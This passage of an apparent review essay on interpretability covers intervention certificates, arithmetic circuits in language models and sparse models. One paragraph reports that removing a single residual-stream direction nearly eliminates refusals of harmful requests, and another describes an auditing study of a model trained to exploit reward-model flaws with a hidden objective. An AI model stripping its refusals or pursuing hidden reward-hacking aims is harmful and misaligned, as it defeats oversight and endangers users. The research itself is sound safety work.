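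M_τ = number of components in the smallest set S with μ_S > τ
```

The donor is the second input in an interchange intervention, and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

The small networks are recurrent, have six hidden units, and are trained to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Suppose the base sequence starts with 101, the donor starts with 100, and both continue with 011. The base has four 1s, so the network answers "even". If a set of hidden units carries the running answer, copying their values from the donor run into the base run after the third bit should change the final answer to "odd".

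He and colleagues tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation. All 30 networks were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of them needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

They then studied indirect object identification in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. They swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word of the prompt. A swap succeeds if the model gives the donor prompt's answer a higher probability than the base prompt's.

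| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

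He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models can have different circuits. The comparison between GPT-2 small and the others supports this well, because no pair of heads in GPT-2 small gets even halfway to working every time. The comparison between seeds is less convincing, because whether a seed model needs two heads or three at the 0.95 threshold depends on whether its best pair scores slightly above or slightly below it. In all five seed models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so these could be five copies of much the same circuit.

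The threshold also causes problems during training. In one language model, the number of heads needed to meet the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back, while task accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A researcher who relied on the circuit's size would have reported a change of mechanism when the scores had only drifted across the threshold.

### The price of a claim

A success rate measured on a sample can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. The usual practice is to score every candidate set on the same prompts and report whether any passes. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so that no set should pass, this practice still produced a pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

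Their alternative is a certificate, a rule that keeps drawing new interventions until the evidence is strong enough, and that accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time however long it runs. For the claim that some small set passes, any rule that is sure to accept the claim when it is true needs on average at least this many interventions:

```
interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / kl(μ, τ)
kl(μ, τ) = μ·ln(μ/τ) + (1−μ)·ln((1−μ)/(1−τ))
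```

α is the permitted error rate and μ is the true success rate of the best set. With α at 0.05 and τ at 0.9, the minimum is about 69 for seed 81, whose best pair scores 0.975. For GPT-2 small, whose best three heads score 0.905, it is about 21,000. The actual certificates took a median of 391 and 93,916 interventions.

GPT-2 small's score is 15 times closer to the threshold than seed 81's, and certifying it took 240 times as many interventions, roughly 15 squared, as the formula implies for small gaps. A claim that only just holds can therefore require too many interventions to establish in practice, even if it sounds no more ambitious than one that holds easily.

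### Live tests on seven language models

He and colleagues then applied the certificates to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where nobody can tabulate every set of heads. The tasks were indirect object identification, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. They worked with 16 combinations of model and task, and for each they did the following:

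1. Search for small sets of heads whose swaps change the answer.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on separate prompts.
3. Register claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" at seven thresholds, with a predicted cost for each.
4. Run new interventions until the certificate accepts the claim or the budget runs out.

Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, each after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on another sample of prompts. The number of interventions fell inside the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The target was 80%, so the ranges were slightly too wide.

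He and colleagues confirmed 220 out of 223 claims, but this is less impressive than it looks because they registered a claim only if some set had already beaten the threshold by at least 0.2 percentage points on the earlier prompts. They therefore expected nearly all the claims to be true. The result shows that they can confirm such claims with a predictable amount of effort, but not what share of published circuit claims would be confirmed.

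Showing that no smaller set works is much more expensive, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues managed this for all single heads, and for all pairs in the models with at most 200,000 pairs. The certified sizes at a threshold of 0.9 for one family of models, Qwen2.5, show where this leads:

| Parameters | Indirect object | Capitals | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
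| 0.5 billion | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 billion | 3–5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 billion | 3–6 | 3 | 3–4 |
| 7.6 billion | 2–7 | not run | not run |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads to recall capitals, while the next smaller and next larger models need exactly three. For indirect objects, the range for the number of heads needed widens as the models grow, partly because the search found larger sets and partly because the largest model had too many pairs to check.

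### What the certificates leave open

All of this concerns sufficiency under one intervention. A certificate for "three heads are enough" means that copying those heads' outputs from the donor at one position makes the model prefer the donor's answer on one distribution of prompts. It does not show which algorithm the model runs.

The copied outputs come from a full run on the donor prompt, so everything earlier in the network helped to produce them. The certificate therefore doesn't show that the three heads perform the task alone. In GPT-2 small, all three belong to a group that the original study of the indirect-object circuit described as steering later heads away from the repeated name. This match is reassuring, but the study's circuit also includes the heads that detect the repetition and the heads that copy the right name. The certificate also doesn't test what the three heads compute,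 so a false account of their computation would receive the same one.

He and colleagues found a similar result for refusals. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests normally, but at most 1.4% after one direction was removed from the residual stream. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, and it is useful for changing that behaviour, but it doesn't show how a model decides that a request is harmful.

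### Addition as a test case

Addition is a natural test of whether a toy network's mechanism also appears in a language model, because researchers have studied modular addition so closely. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the Clock does appear. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

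They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as angles on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix:

```
helix(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 ]
```

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. In 36 + 59, for example, the two numbers sit at 216° and 324° on the circle that repeats every 10. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is where numbers ending in 5 sit. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two numbers sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, where 95 sits.

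To test this causally, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. At the best layer, the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. Principal components, a generic summary with the same number of dimensions, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

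The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 and the generic summary scored 6.65. The models' representation of numbers therefore probably has structure that the helix does not capture.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLPs 14 to 18 use the angle-addition identities, but they couldn't isolate this calculation, and they note that Nanda's team couldn't either.

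The Clock and the Pizza differ in how they combine the two angles. The experiments on GPT-J show only that angles go in and the angle of the sum comes out, which is also true of a Pizza network, so calling the mechanism a Clock goes beyond the evidence. Zhong's test of whether the signal depends on the distance between the two numbers could help tell them apart. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 and 51 are opposite each other, while 36 and 56 coincide. If GPT-J's signal on that circle were much weaker for 36 + 51 than for 36 + 56, the Pizza would look more likely.

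### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, but reached a different conclusion. They think the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly.

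They first found a circuit whose faithfulness under mean ablation was 0.96, then narrowed it down to about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. They sorted these neurons into types by comparing the prompts that activate each neuron with the prompts a rule would cover. This gave a type to 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B.

Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every tested stage of training.

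The results contradicted their prediction that models relying on a bag of rules might give wrong answers where few rules apply. More neurons applied to the sums that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, although their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 is reading the circle that repeats every 10, and a neuron that is active on a range of answers could be reading the line or the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron's input would probably reproduce many of the patterns that Nikankin's team classified as rules. The remaining dispute is whether the model first computes the sum in one shared form that later neurons read, or the neurons contribute separately. Ablating neurons can't settle this, because removing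 them would ruin the answer in either case.

### Addition in a commercial model

Evidence from Anthropic fits parts of both accounts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), studies addition more fully. It introduced the method and also applied it to an 18-layer model.

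The feature for 6 and 9 is active well outside arithmetic exercises. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36, which it could calculate from the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as a lookup table for last digits would imply.

A feature for 6 and 9 looks more like a memorised table than like trigonometry, but the method may exaggerate the resemblance. It replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features trained so that only a few are active at once, and this training could cut a smooth function of two angles into separate cells. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does the right kind of check by running the method where the mechanism is already known. The ideal test for this question would be to run it on a network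 known to add angles and see whether the method produces a lookup table.

Lindsey and colleagues report other limits. The replacement only approximates the model, takes the attention patterns as given, and produced satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The circles from the toy networks reappear in language models, though with periods that suit decimal numbers. Researchers haven't settled the step in the large models that they couldn't settle in the toy networks. Each of the three teams tested its own account with interventions, and each account did reasonably well on those tests. Nobody has yet scored all three accounts on the same model with the same interventions.

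### Steps between toy and frontier models

One way to narrow the gap is to train language models that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the model the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to understand.

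These sparse models learn from ordinary data, so nobody chose their circuits in advance. They are useful for testing criteria because they have fewer places where a mechanism could go unnoticed and fewer small weights for a proof to account for. However, sparsity makes the models less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A criterion could also work on them only because they are sparse, which is also a risk with compiled networks.

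Another approach is to plant a behaviour in a full-sized model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems used to train chatbots, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. Such models are realistic, and researchers can use them to test whether an investigation reaches the right conclusion about a model's aims. But researchers know only the behaviour, because training determined how the model produces it. If two teams had named different layers as the location of the hidden objective, there would have been no known mechanism to check their answers against.

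Sah's compiled arithmetic circuits come closer to what is needed because they put a known mechanism inside a pretrained language model. That model presumably already has its own way of adding small numbers, so researchers could test whether each criterion distinguishes the compiled circuit from the native one on sums that both can do, a comparison that toy networks can't offer. A criterion that attributed a sum to the wrong circuit would have failed in a model of realistic size.

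### The size each criterion has reached

The criteria are at very different stages. These are the largest models on which the studies discussed so far have computed each kind of score:

| Criterion | Largest model | Main obstacle to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Llama3-70B | No known circuit to compare with |
| IIA with a certificate | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion parameters | Too many smaller sets to rule out |
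| Description length of activations | GPT-2, one layer at a time | No agreed way to count a whole mechanism |
| Proof bound for a whole network | One-layer networks, such as one with 8,320 weights | Worst-case errors that compound |

Causal criteria have scaled furthest because they only require running the model. A single intervention takes about as much compute as a normal answer, whatever the explanation being tested. Showing that no smaller explanation would suffice takes much more. In the study by He and colleagues, ruling out each pair of heads took about two interventions. The 7.6-billion-parameter model has 784 heads, which make about 80 million sets of three, so ruling those out at the same rate would take about 160 million interventions.

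Researchers may also be able to run a model without being able to inspect its internals. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically when someone sets the input and reads the output after two steps. No number of such trials can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Outside researchers who can only send prompts to a commercial model are likewise limited to setting inputs and reading outputs. The only proprietary model in the addition studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024), was studied by the company that built it.

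Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues trace one token at a time, and He and colleagues swap heads at one position. Either method could explain a single step in such a chain and miss how the steps fit together.

Description length could already be calculated for Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J. Their formula describes each neuron's input with 27 numbers instead of 10,000 separate values, one for each sum. They applied it to 4,587 neurons, which takes about 124,000 numbers. With the formulas in place of the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with those neurons alone. But the formulas cover only part of the mechanism, and the score would also have to include the bits needed to account for the missing quarter of performance. The rules that Nikankin's team found would need a different code, so the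 choice of code could decide which account looks shorter.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran each model on all 10,000 sums, which already proves its accuracy by brute force, apart from rounding. To improve on this, a proof bound based on an explanation would have to take less computation. There is room for that, since multiplying two matrices as wide as GPT-J's residual stream takes about as much computation as running the model on a dozen tokens, and brute force runs it on 10,000 prompts. But the worst-case errors that ruined the proofs using the least computation for a one-layer network would pass through 28 layers here. If each layer only doubled the uncertainty, it would grow by a factor of more than 200 million.

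Gross's team proved useful guarantees for networks with thousands of weights, and ARC hasn't yet matched sampling on a network with 432 weights. Neither result gives us reason to expect a guarantee for a language model soon. A proof about one component, like the one Yip's team produced for an MLP, might be a more realistic target. MLPs 14 to 18 are the obvious candidates in GPT-J, because proving how they combine the two helices would also help settle whether the model uses the Clock.
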